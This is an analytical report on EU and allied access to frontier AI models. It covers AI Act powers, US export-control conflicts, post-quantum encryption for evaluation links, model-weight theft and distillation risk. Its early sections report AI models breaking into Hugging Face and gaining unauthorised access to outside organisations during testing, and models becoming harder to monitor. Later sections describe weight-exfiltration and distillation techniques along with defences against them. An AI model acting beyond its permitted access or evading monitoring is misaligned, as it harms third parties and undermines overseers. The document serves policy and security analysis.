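The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Virkkunen later said the requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that they covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

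In October Euronews reported that the office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents from the summer. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the office considered insufficient.

The Commission had asked for more information by late November, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

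People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that formal proceedings could open in December or January. The Commission told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). That suggests it had not yet demanded access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. ENISA got access to Mythos 5 because Anthropic offered it in May.

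Some campaigners want the Commission to go further. Uuk describes an open letter from three civil society groups, joined by several researchers and members of the European Parliament. They want the EU to be able to verify what developers report, because it currently relies on the companies' own declarations for the most demanding duties.

### Models that are not on sale in Europe

The Act applies to companies outside the EU if they place a general-purpose model on the EU market. But Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations* sets out that the Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and both summer incidents happened during tests.

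Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. A Commission official replied anonymously that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, adds that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

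The comparison is a good reason to have a rule for such escapes, but it doesn't show that the AI Act contains one. The Act's application depends on whether a company placed the model on the market, and an escaped model can harm Europeans who were never offered it. The Commission has a much stronger argument if the model later went on sale in Europe. Stanciuc's sources suggest that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, and a developer that tests a model carelessly and then sells it may well have neglected that duty.

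Allied testers are most interested in unreleased or restricted models, which the AI Office is least able to reach. Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations in September. On Scannell's reading, the AI Office could not demand access to it, and the anonymous official's position would help little unless the model escapes. The Commission may therefore have been too confident in May that its new powers could get it access to Mythos.

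Lending a model to ENISA for tests might bring the model under the Act, but only if the loan counts as supplying it commercially, which seems doubtful. If it did count, developers would have a new reason to refuse such loans. According to Cornelißen, the Commission would not say in September which versions of the models were available in the EU, so it is hard to tell which ones it believes it can regulate.

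### If Brussels requires access and Washington forbids it

This conflict has not happened yet. The US government lifted its June export controls 33 days before the European Commission's enforcement powers began. But the Commerce Department can still impose new controls by letter, and neither Article 92 nor the access rules in the implementing regulation makes an exception for a developer whose government forbids access.

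| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR transfer rules | Companies and most public bodies that send personal data out of the EU | A permitted route for the transfer |
| AI Act information and access powers | The developer, or its representative in the EU | Answers and access by a deadline |
| AI Act confidentiality rules | The Commission and its experts | Protection of business secrets |
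| US is-informed letter | The company that receives it | A licence before the export |

Suppose the AI Office orders an American company to provide the weights of a model on sale in Europe, and the US Commerce Department then requires a licence to give any foreign person access to those weights. The company would face conflicting demands, because the Commission cannot order Commerce to grant the licence and Commerce cannot cancel the European deadline. The company would still have several lawful options.

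1. It can apply for a licence and ask the AI Office for more time. The Commission sets the deadline, so it can wait if it wants to. If it fines the company instead, it must show intent or negligence, and a prompt licence application would help the company's defence.

2. It can offer access that the letter does not cover. If Commerce restricted only the weights, the evaluators could use the model remotely. If Commerce restricted all foreign use, as it did in June, the company could still provide documents and existing test results, unless they contained controlled technology.

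3. It can propose that American experts run the evaluation in the United States. The regulation's independence criteria for outside experts do not mention nationality. But Commerce might treat someone working for the Commission as the Commission itself, so the company should get its agreement first.

4. It can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU courts or the letter in an American one. Either case could outlast the model's commercial life.

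5. It can take the model off the European market. This would probably prevent new demands over that model, but not an investigation of what the company did while it was on sale.

The company cannot lawfully hand over the weights without the licence. People who wilfully break American export law can be imprisoned for up to 20 years, while fines under the AI Act fall on the company, so most executives would follow American law if they had to choose between the two.

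The Commission's leverage depends on how much the US Commerce Department has forbidden. If the department has barred all foreigners from a model, a threat to withdraw it from Europe adds nothing. If the department allows sales but forbids close inspection, the threat is serious because the company could lose its European customers.

### What each view can draw from these rules

Supporters of national review can accept much of the AI Act. The Commission's powers mainly concern models that have reached the European market, so a 30-day American review before launch would not normally breach any EU obligation. Supporters have more reason to object if the Commission demands a model's weights, because an additional copy in Brussels could be stolen or end up with a hostile state.

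The Act gives a group of allies a bargaining tool, but limits what the EU can share with them. The Commission may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if it has a confidentiality arrangement with them. AISI and CAISI are testing bodies without regulatory powers, so the arrangement might have to name them for the Commission to share such information with them.

Advocates of self-reliance can point out that the right to inspect a model does not include the right to use it. A hospital gains no access to Mythos 5 when the AI Office evaluates it, and would lose any access it had if the Commission recalled the model. Keeping European data on systems that European organisations run also avoids most of the uncertainty over transfers to the United States.

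Private testing could ease both legal problems, because regulators would have fewer objections if the tester never saw the personal data or the weights. Regulators would still have to accept the method, and some access requests are meant to obtain the same information it would hide.

Courts can settle parts of the conflict. The Latombe ruling will decide whether companies can keep relying on the Data Privacy Framework, and a challenge to a fine under the AI Act could establish whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. An American ruling that remote use is not an export would remove most of the conflict over remote evaluations, but not the conflict over weights.

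No court can bind both the European Commission and the US Commerce Department, so the remaining issues need an agreement. The EU is seeking a global AI pact through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and von der Leyen expects talks with the new US Congress on global rules to take time. A narrower deal would be enough for evaluations. Commerce could exempt the AI Office's testers from any licence requirement, and the Commission could agree to test models on the developer's servers unless it had a specific need for the weights. Commerce already wrote one such exemption for American organisations in June.

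## How safe the encrypted link between allies is

If the AI Office tests an American model on the developer's own servers, every prompt and reply crosses the Atlantic on cables that neither side controls. Modern encryption protects this traffic well when both ends use current software. A future quantum computer or the mathematical weaknesses that AI models found in 2026 could weaken that protection.

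### How two institutes set up a protected connection

Most protected connections use TLS, the protocol web browsers use for secure sites. Its current version is TLS 1.3. Suppose AISI in London wants to send test results to a CAISI server in Maryland.

Each institute first needs a certificate, a file that ties its name to a public key. The institute keeps the matching private key secret and uses it to make signatures that anyone with the public key can check. A certificate authority signs the file to vouch for the name. Browsers accept certificates from many such authorities, so an intruder at any one of them can impersonate almost any website. In 2011 hackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar, and someone used a forged Google certificate to spy on users in Iran. Two institutes can reduce this risk by accepting certificates only from authorities they have chosen.

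The two machines then go through a handshake.

1. AISI's machine sends a list of the encryption methods it supports and a key share, a value it has just computed from a random secret.

2. CAISI's machine picks a method and returns its own key share. Each machine combines its own secret with the other's share, and both arrive at the same result, which never crosses the network. They encrypt everything after this point.

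3. CAISI's machine sends its certificate and signs a digest of the conversation so far. The signature proves that it holds the right private key and that nobody altered the opening messages. It also asks for AISI's certificate, which an ordinary website would not do.

4. AISI's machine checks all this and replies with its own certificate and signature. Each side also sends a check value computed from the shared secret and the conversation. If any check fails, the connection closes.

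5. The data now flows under authenticated encryption, which scrambles each record and attaches a tag. If someone changes a single bit on the way, the tag no longer matches and the receiver rejects the record.

6. Both machines delete the keys when the session ends, and the next full handshake starts with new secrets.

The key agreement in step 2 usually relies on an elliptic curve, a set of points with its own rule for addition. Both machines use the same starting point *G*. AISI picks a secret number *a* and sends *aG*, which is *G* added to itself *a* times. CAISI picks *b* and sends *bG*. AISI then computes *a*(*bG*), CAISI computes *b*(*aG*), and both get *abG*. An eavesdropper sees *aG* and *bG* but needs *a* or *b* to compute *abG*. On a 256-bit curve, the best published attack by an ordinary computer takes about 2^128 steps, far more than all the world's computers could manage.

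Using fresh secrets for each session limits the damage if a private key is later stolen. Someone who steals CAISI's key next year could impersonate CAISI, but could not use the key to decrypt traffic recorded this year. Older versions of TLS allowed a method in which one stolen RSA key could decrypt every recorded session. TLS 1.3 removed that method. In December, the NSA told operators of American national security systems to move to TLS 1.3, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

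### What an eavesdropper still learns

The network has to deliver the packets, so anyone watching it can see which addresses are communicating, when, and how much they send. The first message usually also shows the server's name. Heavy traffic between AISI and one developer a few weeks before an expected launch could reveal a test that AISI had hidden behind code names. The amount of data can also hint at what is being sent, because a set of prompts is tiny compared with a copy of a frontier model's weights.

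Microsoft researchers showed in 2025 that the size and timing of encrypted packets can reveal the topic of a chatbot conversation, even though the words stay hidden. Padding the messages and sending dummy traffic make the topic harder to infer but use extra bandwidth.

The link's protection ends where the receiver decrypts the data. That can be earlier than the sender expects, because many organisations let a cloud company decrypt traffic at the edge of their network and pass it on. LLaMA's weights leaked after Meta had delivered them to approved researchers, so better encryption during delivery would not have prevented the leak. Keeping data hidden while a computer processes it requires different technology.

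### Recording now and decrypting later

A large enough quantum computer could work out *a* from *aG* with a method that Peter Shor published in 1994. The same method would break RSA, which depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Nobody is known to have such a machine. But an eavesdropper can store encrypted traffic today and decrypt it if one is built, and NSA (2026) warns that adversaries are already storing it. Fresh keys don't prevent this, because the recorded traffic contains both key shares.

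According to a rule from the cryptographer Michele Mosca, if data must stay secret for *x* years, the move to new encryption takes *y* years, and a quantum computer that can break the current encryption arrives in *z* years, then some data is at risk whenever *x* + *y* is greater than *z*. For example, if an ally needs five more years to upgrade and shares patient records that must stay private for 30, that computer would have to be at least 35 years away for all the records to be safe.

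In AI exchanges, the time that data must stay secret (*x*) varies widely. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, so a spy who decrypts today's frontier weights in 2036 will probably get an obsolete model. Most test results become outdated just as fast. But test questions stay dangerous if they draw on knowledge of how to make a pathogen, and the names of vetted staff stay sensitive throughout their careers. The security researcher Steven Bellovin makes a similar distinction in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), writing that the NSA, unlike most people, has secrets to keep for 75 years or more.

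### The replacement algorithms

In 2024 NIST published two standards that address this threat. FIPS 203 defines ML-KEM, which replaces the key agreement in step 2, and FIPS 204 defines ML-DSA, which replaces the signatures in steps 3 and 4. The encryption in step 5 can stay, because known quantum attacks on AES-256, a common choice, would still take about 2^128 steps.

ML-KEM hides a secret by adding small errors. AISI's machine picks a secret *s* and a small error *e*, then sends *A* and *t* = *As* + *e*. Here *A* is a random grid of polynomials, and all arithmetic wraps around at 3,329. Anyone could solve for *s* with ordinary algebra if *e* were left out, but adding it makes the best known methods take impractically long, even on a quantum computer.

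CAISI's machine picks a random message *m* and small random values *r*, *e*₁ and *e*₂. It sends *u* = *A*ᵀ*r* + *e*₁ and *v* = *t*ᵀ*r* + *e*₂ + *m*·*q*/2, where *q* is 3,329. AISI's machine computes *v* − *s*ᵀ*u*. The large terms cancel, leaving *m*·*q*/2 plus a small error, and rounding recovers each bit of *m*. Both machines derive the shared secret from *m*. The full standard adds rounding, compression and checks against tampered messages.

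Cryptographers have studied this problem for less time than factoring, so many systems use a hybrid. The two machines run an elliptic-curve exchange and ML-KEM side by side and feed both results into the session key. An attacker then has to break both. The most common hybrid combines the 256-bit curve X25519 with ML-KEM-768, the middle of the standard's three sizes.

| Method | Use | Public key or first share (bytes) | Reply, ciphertext or signature (bytes) |
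|---|---|---|---|
| X25519 | Key agreement | 32 | 32 |
| ML-KEM-768 | Key agreement | 1,184 | 1,088 |
| X25519 with ML-KEM-768 | Key agreement | 1,216 | 1,120 |
| ML-KEM-1024 | Key agreement | 1,568 | 1,568 |
| ECDSA on P-256 | Signature | 64 | 64 |
| ML-DSA-65 | Signature | 1,952 | 3,309 |
| ML-DSA-87 | Signature | 2,592 | 4,627 |

The hybrid adds about 2.3 kilobytes to a handshake, which hardly matters to institutes exchanging large files. The signatures are a bigger burden because one handshake may carry several, and old hardware may have too little memory for them.

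For a long time, replacing the old signature method seemed less urgent than replacing key agreement, because nobody can impersonate CAISI in a session that has already ended. Devices that check their own software are an exception, since some have the old signature method built in and can't change it.

Allies have also disagreed about hybrids. German and French security agencies recommended them, while the NSA preferred ML-KEM alone. The cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) points out in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that the NSA accepted the common hybrid in its December advisory for the sake of speed. This acceptance makes it easier for American and European agencies to agree on a method.

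### Three timetables

CNSA 2.0 is the NSA's list of approved algorithms for national security systems. It requires ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-87, the largest sizes of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Nextgov's *NSA Releases Post-Quantum Algorithms, Aims for Full Implementation by 2035* (2022) reported that the NSA aimed to complete the move to post-quantum algorithms by 2035.

Accounts of the deadline for other American agencies conflict. Otto reports that an executive order this year moved it from 2035 to 2030. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the order kept 2035 for the full transition and set earlier dates for the most important systems. Matishak and Martin's account is more likely to be correct because it matches the dates in NIST's October transition report, which EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) describes.

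Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) did not change its own dates after the American warning in December, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice* (2026). The joint roadmap that EU member states published in June 2025 is a recommendation.

| Who | First date | Main date | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | 1 January 2027: new purchases must comply | – | 2035 |
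| Other US federal agencies | – | 2030 for key agreement and 2031 for signatures, in high-value systems | 2035 |
| UK | 2028: plans ready | 1 January 2031 for the highest priorities | 2035 |
| EU | End of 2026: national work under way | End of 2030 for high-risk uses | 2035 for as many other systems as feasible |

The American dates may move again, since NIST has promised a faster timeline, according to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) have already set faster timelines for themselves and plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. The developer's end of a link to an allied government may therefore be better protected than the government's end for several years.

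#### Why the weaker end decides

TLS can only use a method that both machines support. If AISI offers the hybrid and its partner has not installed ML-KEM, the two normally fall back to X25519 alone. An eavesdropper who records that session can decrypt it once X25519 is broken, despite AISI's upgrade. If AISI finishes on time at the start of 2031 and a partner takes until the end of 2035, they could exchange vulnerable traffic for five years.

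AISI can set its machines to refuse such connections, but then it can't work with that partner online. It could send someone with the most sensitive files on a disk, or encrypt those files separately before sending them, though the partner would then need ML-KEM software to open them.

Signatures are harder to fix one link at a time because a machine that still trusts old certificates can accept a forged one even after its owner installs ML-DSA. Valsorda therefore considers authentication secure only when no vulnerable certificates remain trusted. A report is also at risk if AISI sends it to Canberra over a strong link and Canberra forwards it over a weak one, because an eavesdropper only has to record the second transmission.

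### What the AI results change

In 2026, AI systems produced several results that sounded alarming for encryption. They range from a theoretical assumption that can no longer be relied on to a probable weakness in methods that half the internet uses.

#### A lost assumption

The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the time needed to solve a logic puzzle called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October with a machine-checked proof. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Many theorists had used the hypothesis to argue that other problems are hard, and those arguments no longer hold.

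Engineers never relied on it to choose key sizes. They base those on the best known attack on each cipher. For example, a method for factoring in less than exponential time has been known for decades, and RSA is still in use with keys long enough to allow for it.

The refutation also concerns how running time grows for very large puzzles, which may matter little at the size of a real key. Suppose someone wrote the search for a 128-bit AES key as a puzzle with 10,000 variables, and a new method solved it in 2^(*n*/log₂ *n*) steps. That grows more slowly than exponential time, but it still comes to about 2^750 steps, far more than the 2^128 needed to try every key. An attacker would need a much faster method than the refutation guarantees.

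#### Short RSA keys

*Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, reduced the cost of forging signatures with 1,024-bit RSA keys and found a cheaper way to factor such keys. Keys of 2,048 bits and more remain secure.

In September the engineer Stephen Weis broke an 896-bit RSA key in ten days, using factoring software he had adapted with Claude and about 30 GPU-years of computing (Eisele, 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*). By the usual estimates, a 2,048-bit key takes about four billion times more work to break than even a 1,024-bit one.

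Standards bodies dropped 1,024-bit keys more than a decade ago, so an up-to-date institute should have none. An old device that still accepts them could admit an impostor or install forged software. If the device uses the old RSA key exchange, an attacker who factors its key can also decrypt traffic recorded earlier.

#### The new standards under attack

In July, Anthropic's Mythos Preview found a weakness in HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering for a future standard. Birch (2026) reports in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that the weakness cut the work of recovering a key from about 2^64 operations to 2^38 for the smallest test version, and that HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme. No ally had to replace anything, because HAWK had never become a standard.

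On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on structured lattices, the family of mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Bellovin calls it extremely interesting, but says it has little practical relevance without a quantum computer "noticeably larger than the size of the universe". NIST (2026) remains confident in its standards. Valsorda finds the result reassuring because it suggests the AI companies have been attacking these algorithms and this is the best they could find.

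#### The weakness nobody will describe

The NSA gave a more serious warning on 2 December, when it disclosed that AI companies had found weaknesses in some encryption now in use. It did not name the methods. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their unreleased models had found flaws in the underlying mathematics. The two companies and the American agencies say there is no immediate threat to the public.

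Valsorda infers that the problem lies in 256-bit elliptic curves, including P-256 and X25519, which protect most web traffic that has not yet moved to ML-KEM. The NSA told operators to look for uses of curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521, but still accepts 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap. In *What do we do with keys?*, the developer Garrett (2026) cautions that a method's absence from the NSA's list doesn't make it insecure, because the agency usually recommends only one method of each kind.

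The list alone is thin evidence, but the cryptographer Bruce Schneier has also heard from a source he trusts that someone has broken P-256. Cryptographers, though, call a system "broken" if any attack on it takes less computation than expected. Matthew Prince of Cloudflare, which the government briefed, advises people to assume RSA is affected too. Bellovin reads the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA as a sign that AI has made no progress on factoring. For now, the best guess is that elliptic curves are affected, and RSA looks safer.

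*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports two further unconfirmed claims. One is speculation that the attack on a 256-bit curve now takes about 2^85 steps instead of 2^128, which would be expensive but perhaps within reach of a rich government. The same improvement would leave P-384 at 2^128, which fits the NSA's advice. The other claim comes from the security writer Marin Ivezic, whose sources say the company concerned needs at least six months to demonstrate the attack.

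If both are right, *z* in Mosca's sum could be closer to one year than to ten for traffic that relies on these curves alone. A spy could then decrypt traffic recorded this month while the weights and test results in it were still useful.

The hybrid would also give less protection if ML-KEM failed. Engineers kept X25519 for that case, but they may now depend on ML-KEM alone. Partners who want a stronger second algorithm can pair ML-KEM-1024 with P-384.

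### How much the link matters to the dispute

Better encryption would not have prevented the 2026 cutoffs, which were about who could use a model and who tested it first. The diversion risk Lutnick cited mostly arises after the ally has decrypted the model's replies.

But the December warning itself involved sharing between allies, and access was again unequal. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Germany's BSI was still examining rumours that someone had broken 2,048-bit RSA two days before the public warning. Nobody has said publicly whether the United States had briefed Germany.

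Supporters of national review have a good case for secrecy here, because every extra person who knows the attack could leak it before allies have upgraded. But the United States needs its allies to upgrade, since a weak server in Berlin exposes whatever an American agency sends there. The NSA therefore kept the attack secret and published the remedy. Any ally can apply that remedy without permission, and a letter from the Commerce Department cannot disable a published algorithm that an ally runs on its own machines.

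Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the NSA has halted the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed a "first look" at future findings. Under that arrangement, an ally outside the classified channels would depend on how quickly the NSA chose to warn everyone.

A strong link could still be one of the published conditions that Hurel wants for trusted partners. It is unusually easy to check with two test connections. One offers ML-KEM to see whether the partner's server accepts it, and the other offers only older methods to see whether the server refuses them.

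## Whether shared access lets a model be stolen or copied

Encryption protects a model's replies while they travel between allies, but a thief can still attack the developer's or the tester's machines and might take the weights. A rival might train a copy on the model's replies, and someone with a valid login might use the model to do harm. Developers already face all of these risks at home, so the security case against giving allies access depends on how much risk that access adds.

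### Stealing the weights

Most discussions of weight security use a scale from RAND, an American research institute. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) sets out five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger attacker than the one below it.

| Level | Strongest attacker it should stop | Attacker's rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
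| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | A top state agency on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. It aimed these mainly at skilled attackers without state backing, which is closest to SL3. Its stated limits were much the same in August 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's document, the protections cover criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities.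 Anthropic says that no frontier developer is secure against those insiders and states.

Outsiders cannot verify much of this. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that developers' safety frameworks sometimes lack independent audits. But Anthropic's admission of a weakness is easier to believe than a claim of strength would be, because a company has little reason to invent a weakness.

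The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from frontier developers, wants developers to be able to reach the top security level by 2028 or 2029. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. In October, it reported that it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, though it had put less work into physical protection. Competition also slows progress. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company now thinks some of its earlier safety commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because it might fall behind if they don't.

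Anthropic's admission supports Geoffrey Irving's warning that a hostile state could steal models from the developers themselves.

### How long a theft would take

Model weights have some natural protection against theft because the files are so large. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. Sending it over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about 2.2 hours. If the data centre limits outgoing data to ten gigabytes a day, sending it takes 100 days.

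The cap gives defenders time to notice a theft. If they have a 5% chance of spotting it on any given day, a theft that takes 100 days has less than a 1% chance of going unnoticed. Compression weakens this protection. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) shrank a small model about 16-fold with little loss. That would cut the 100 days to about two weeks, since the 16-fold figure starts from two bytes per parameter, and the thief would then escape notice about half the time. A developer therefore needs a much tighter cap than the raw file size suggests.

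A tight cap on outgoing data is practical only where little legitimate data has to leave the data centre. Ten gigabytes holds about 2.5 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) at four bytes each. That is ample for a testing institute but could be too little for a chatbot with millions of users, so a data centre that serves only testers could have a stricter cap than one that serves the public.

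The developer can also check the model's outgoing replies. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes testing whether the genuine model would have produced each reply, which limits how much stolen data a thief can hide in the replies. Anthropic has run a prototype that checks whether replies in live traffic come from a particular set of weights.

Remote access adds very little to the risk of weight theft, because the tester never holds the weights. Brown and colleagues cite 2024 work in which researchers recovered a model's exact final layer through its ordinary interface. But that layer is a small part of the model, and a paying customer could have recovered it the same way.

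### A copy on an ally's soil

Hosting the weights abroad raises the risk of theft because it gives thieves a second target. Suppose, using invented figures, that the weights have a 2% chance of being stolen from the developer's site in a year and a 5% chance of being stolen from the allied site, which has weaker protection. If the two risks are independent, the chance of a theft from at least one site is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95, or 6.9%. Most of that risk comes from the weaker site.

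The cap also makes it hard to deliver the copy to London. At ten gigabytes a day, an uncompressed one-terabyte model would take 100 days to arrive. By then, the best open-weight model might be about as good for general work, going by Raschka's three-month estimate.

The developer could instead send an encrypted disk by courier. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the task force's draft, requires this for any transfer above the cap. Under the draft, the weights would stay in "enclaves", each inside a single building, with no direct network connection between them. Every new version of the model would then need another delivery, which is awkward for a tester who may receive several versions in the month before a launch.

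A cap also doesn't stop someone from stealing a disk that holds the weights. The ally's staff would control the building, and its courts and police could demand entry. Some chips can hide the weights from whoever runs the machine, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that commercial designs exclude physical attacks from their threat models.

Hosting abroad may still add less risk than the simple sum suggests. Developers already run models in many data centres, and Anthropic's risk report says it is adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies. A well-built British site could be safer than some of those. Thiergart and colleagues doubt whether a private company can vet its staff well enough to stop a top state agency. Governments have security clearances and criminal penalties, so an allied government might guard against insiders better than the developer.

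At the highest security level, Thiergart and colleagues forbid any connection between the protected network and the outside world, which would change remote testing too. A tester at an ordinary desk in London could not log in, and AISI would need its own secure rooms inside the developer's network. Traffic between buildings would pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, but the draft leaves open whether even this can protect a long-distance link against a state. Better protection for weights could therefore force allies to choose between testing from a secure room and having no access.

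Developers also have know-how to protect, such as a training method that saves months of work. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a spy can pick up some of this know-how from a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. The report lists 44 ways to steal it and proposes five separate security levels for protecting it. Joint research with an ally adds to this risk, but ordinary testing adds little because testers study the model, not the training methods.

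### Copying a model through its replies

To distil a model, someone writes many prompts that exercise one skill, such as fixing software, and trains a weaker model on the original model's answers. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but they object when competitors do it to them.

The number of answers needed varies widely. In January 2025 DeepSeek said it had trained smaller open models on about 800,000 samples prepared with its own R1 model. The same month, researchers at Stanford and other institutions showed that 1,000 examples of reasoning from a Google model could make an open model much better at competition mathematics. The open model probably had most of the ability already and learned from the examples how to use it. OpenAI said that month that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling OpenAI's models, but gave no figures.

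Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so no single account needed to stand out. Anthropic does not sell access in China, and the copiers used resellers who spread the traffic over many accounts and mixed it with unrelated requests. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

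Anthropic found the campaigns by looking across accounts. It noticed shared payment methods, coordinated timing and tens of thousands of similar prompts about the same narrow skill. In DeepSeek's case, it traced accounts to individual researchers. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

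The figures are good evidence of large-scale copying but weaker evidence of what it achieved, because Anthropic did not publish any measurement of how much the Chinese models improved as a result. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges look small beside its own 800,000 samples, and Brown and colleagues note that models copied this way usually perform significantly worse than the original. Anthropic also used the campaigns to argue for export controls, which it has long supported.

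#### How much a testing institute collects

For its risk report, Anthropic counted a distillation attack as successful if it collected roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and produced a real improvement at high-risk tasks such as coding, cyberattacks or biology. In its best-documented test, AISI ran one cyber challenge only 122 times, with several models, between 25 and 28 July. But many evaluations can together produce far more transcripts. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 from cyber evaluations when it looked for incidents.

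| Activity | Volume |
|---|---|
| Mathematics experiment, January 2025 | 1,000 examples |
| Anthropic's threshold for a successful attack | About 10,000 transcripts |
| DeepSeek's use of Claude | More than 150,000 exchanges |
| Moonshot AI's use of Claude | More than 3.4 million exchanges |
| MiniMax's use of Claude | More than 13 million exchanges |
| One AISI challenge, July 2026 | 122 runs |
| Cyber-evaluation transcripts that Anthropic scanned | About 141,000 transcripts |

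AISI's figures count test runs while the DeepSeek and MiniMax figures count exchanges, which makes AISI's numbers look smaller than they are. A cyber test gives the model a long task, and each step can count as an exchange. If a run takes 200 steps, AISI's 122 runs come to 24,400 exchanges. At that rate, an institute would need 750 runs to equal DeepSeek's total, which a busy one could reach in a year, and 65,000 runs to match MiniMax's.

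Volume alone therefore doesn't rule out an institute as a source of training data, but other facts make it a less likely one. The developer knows who the institute is, and AISI has no rival model to train. Running the same challenge 122 times also teaches a copier much less than running 122 different challenges would.

The greater danger is that someone steals the transcripts that AISI keeps. If each is a megabyte, 10,000 of them total ten gigabytes and can be copied over a gigabit line in 80 seconds. The cap that protects the weights does not protect the transcripts, because they have already left the developer's building.

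Testers' transcripts may also be more useful than the public's to someone trying to copy a model. Anthropic shows most users only a summary of the model's reasoning. For Fable 5 it added a second defence, in which a smaller model paraphrases the notes Claude writes between steps of a task. Models that Anthropic trained on the altered transcripts improved clearly less at coding and cyber tasks than those trained on unaltered ones, though results for biology were mixed. Anthropic says the defences are "not yet highly robust", and the paraphrasing covered only Fable 5 at the time. Testers who receive Mythos 5 without paraphrasing, or who obtain the full reasoning to understand a failure, would therefore hold transcripts that are more useful for copying the model.

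A careful institute adds almost nothing to the risk of distillation for a model already on sale, because anyone who wants to copy the model can buy access through a reseller. Before launch, the institute's transcripts may be among the few outside the company, and stealing them could give a rival a few weeks' head start. For a restricted model such as Mythos 5, AISI is one more organisation with access, in addition to more than 100 American ones.

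### Misuse by people with valid access

Most leaks on record came through contractors. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in April that a private group had been using Mythos Preview since its release. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup, to guess where to find the model. According to the report, the group had not used the model for cyberattacks.

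The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes what may be the same breach. Contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key, a password that lets software use a model. The key worked for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic learned of this from an outsider's tip and shut off access within 90 minutes. The contractors took no weights or customer data.

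In a larger failure, from May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people working for Anthropic's vendors used its models without the filters that block help with biological weapons. They made around 133 million exchanges. The vendors had vetted these people, but often with screening too weak to stop someone who wanted to misuse the models. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse.

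AISI has a little over 100 technical staff, so Anthropic's vendors had given several hundred times as many people unfiltered access. An official who worries about giving one more institute access has much more reason to worry about those vendors. AISI still poses a risk, because its staff use newer models with more safeguards turned off and are trained to find dangerous abilities.

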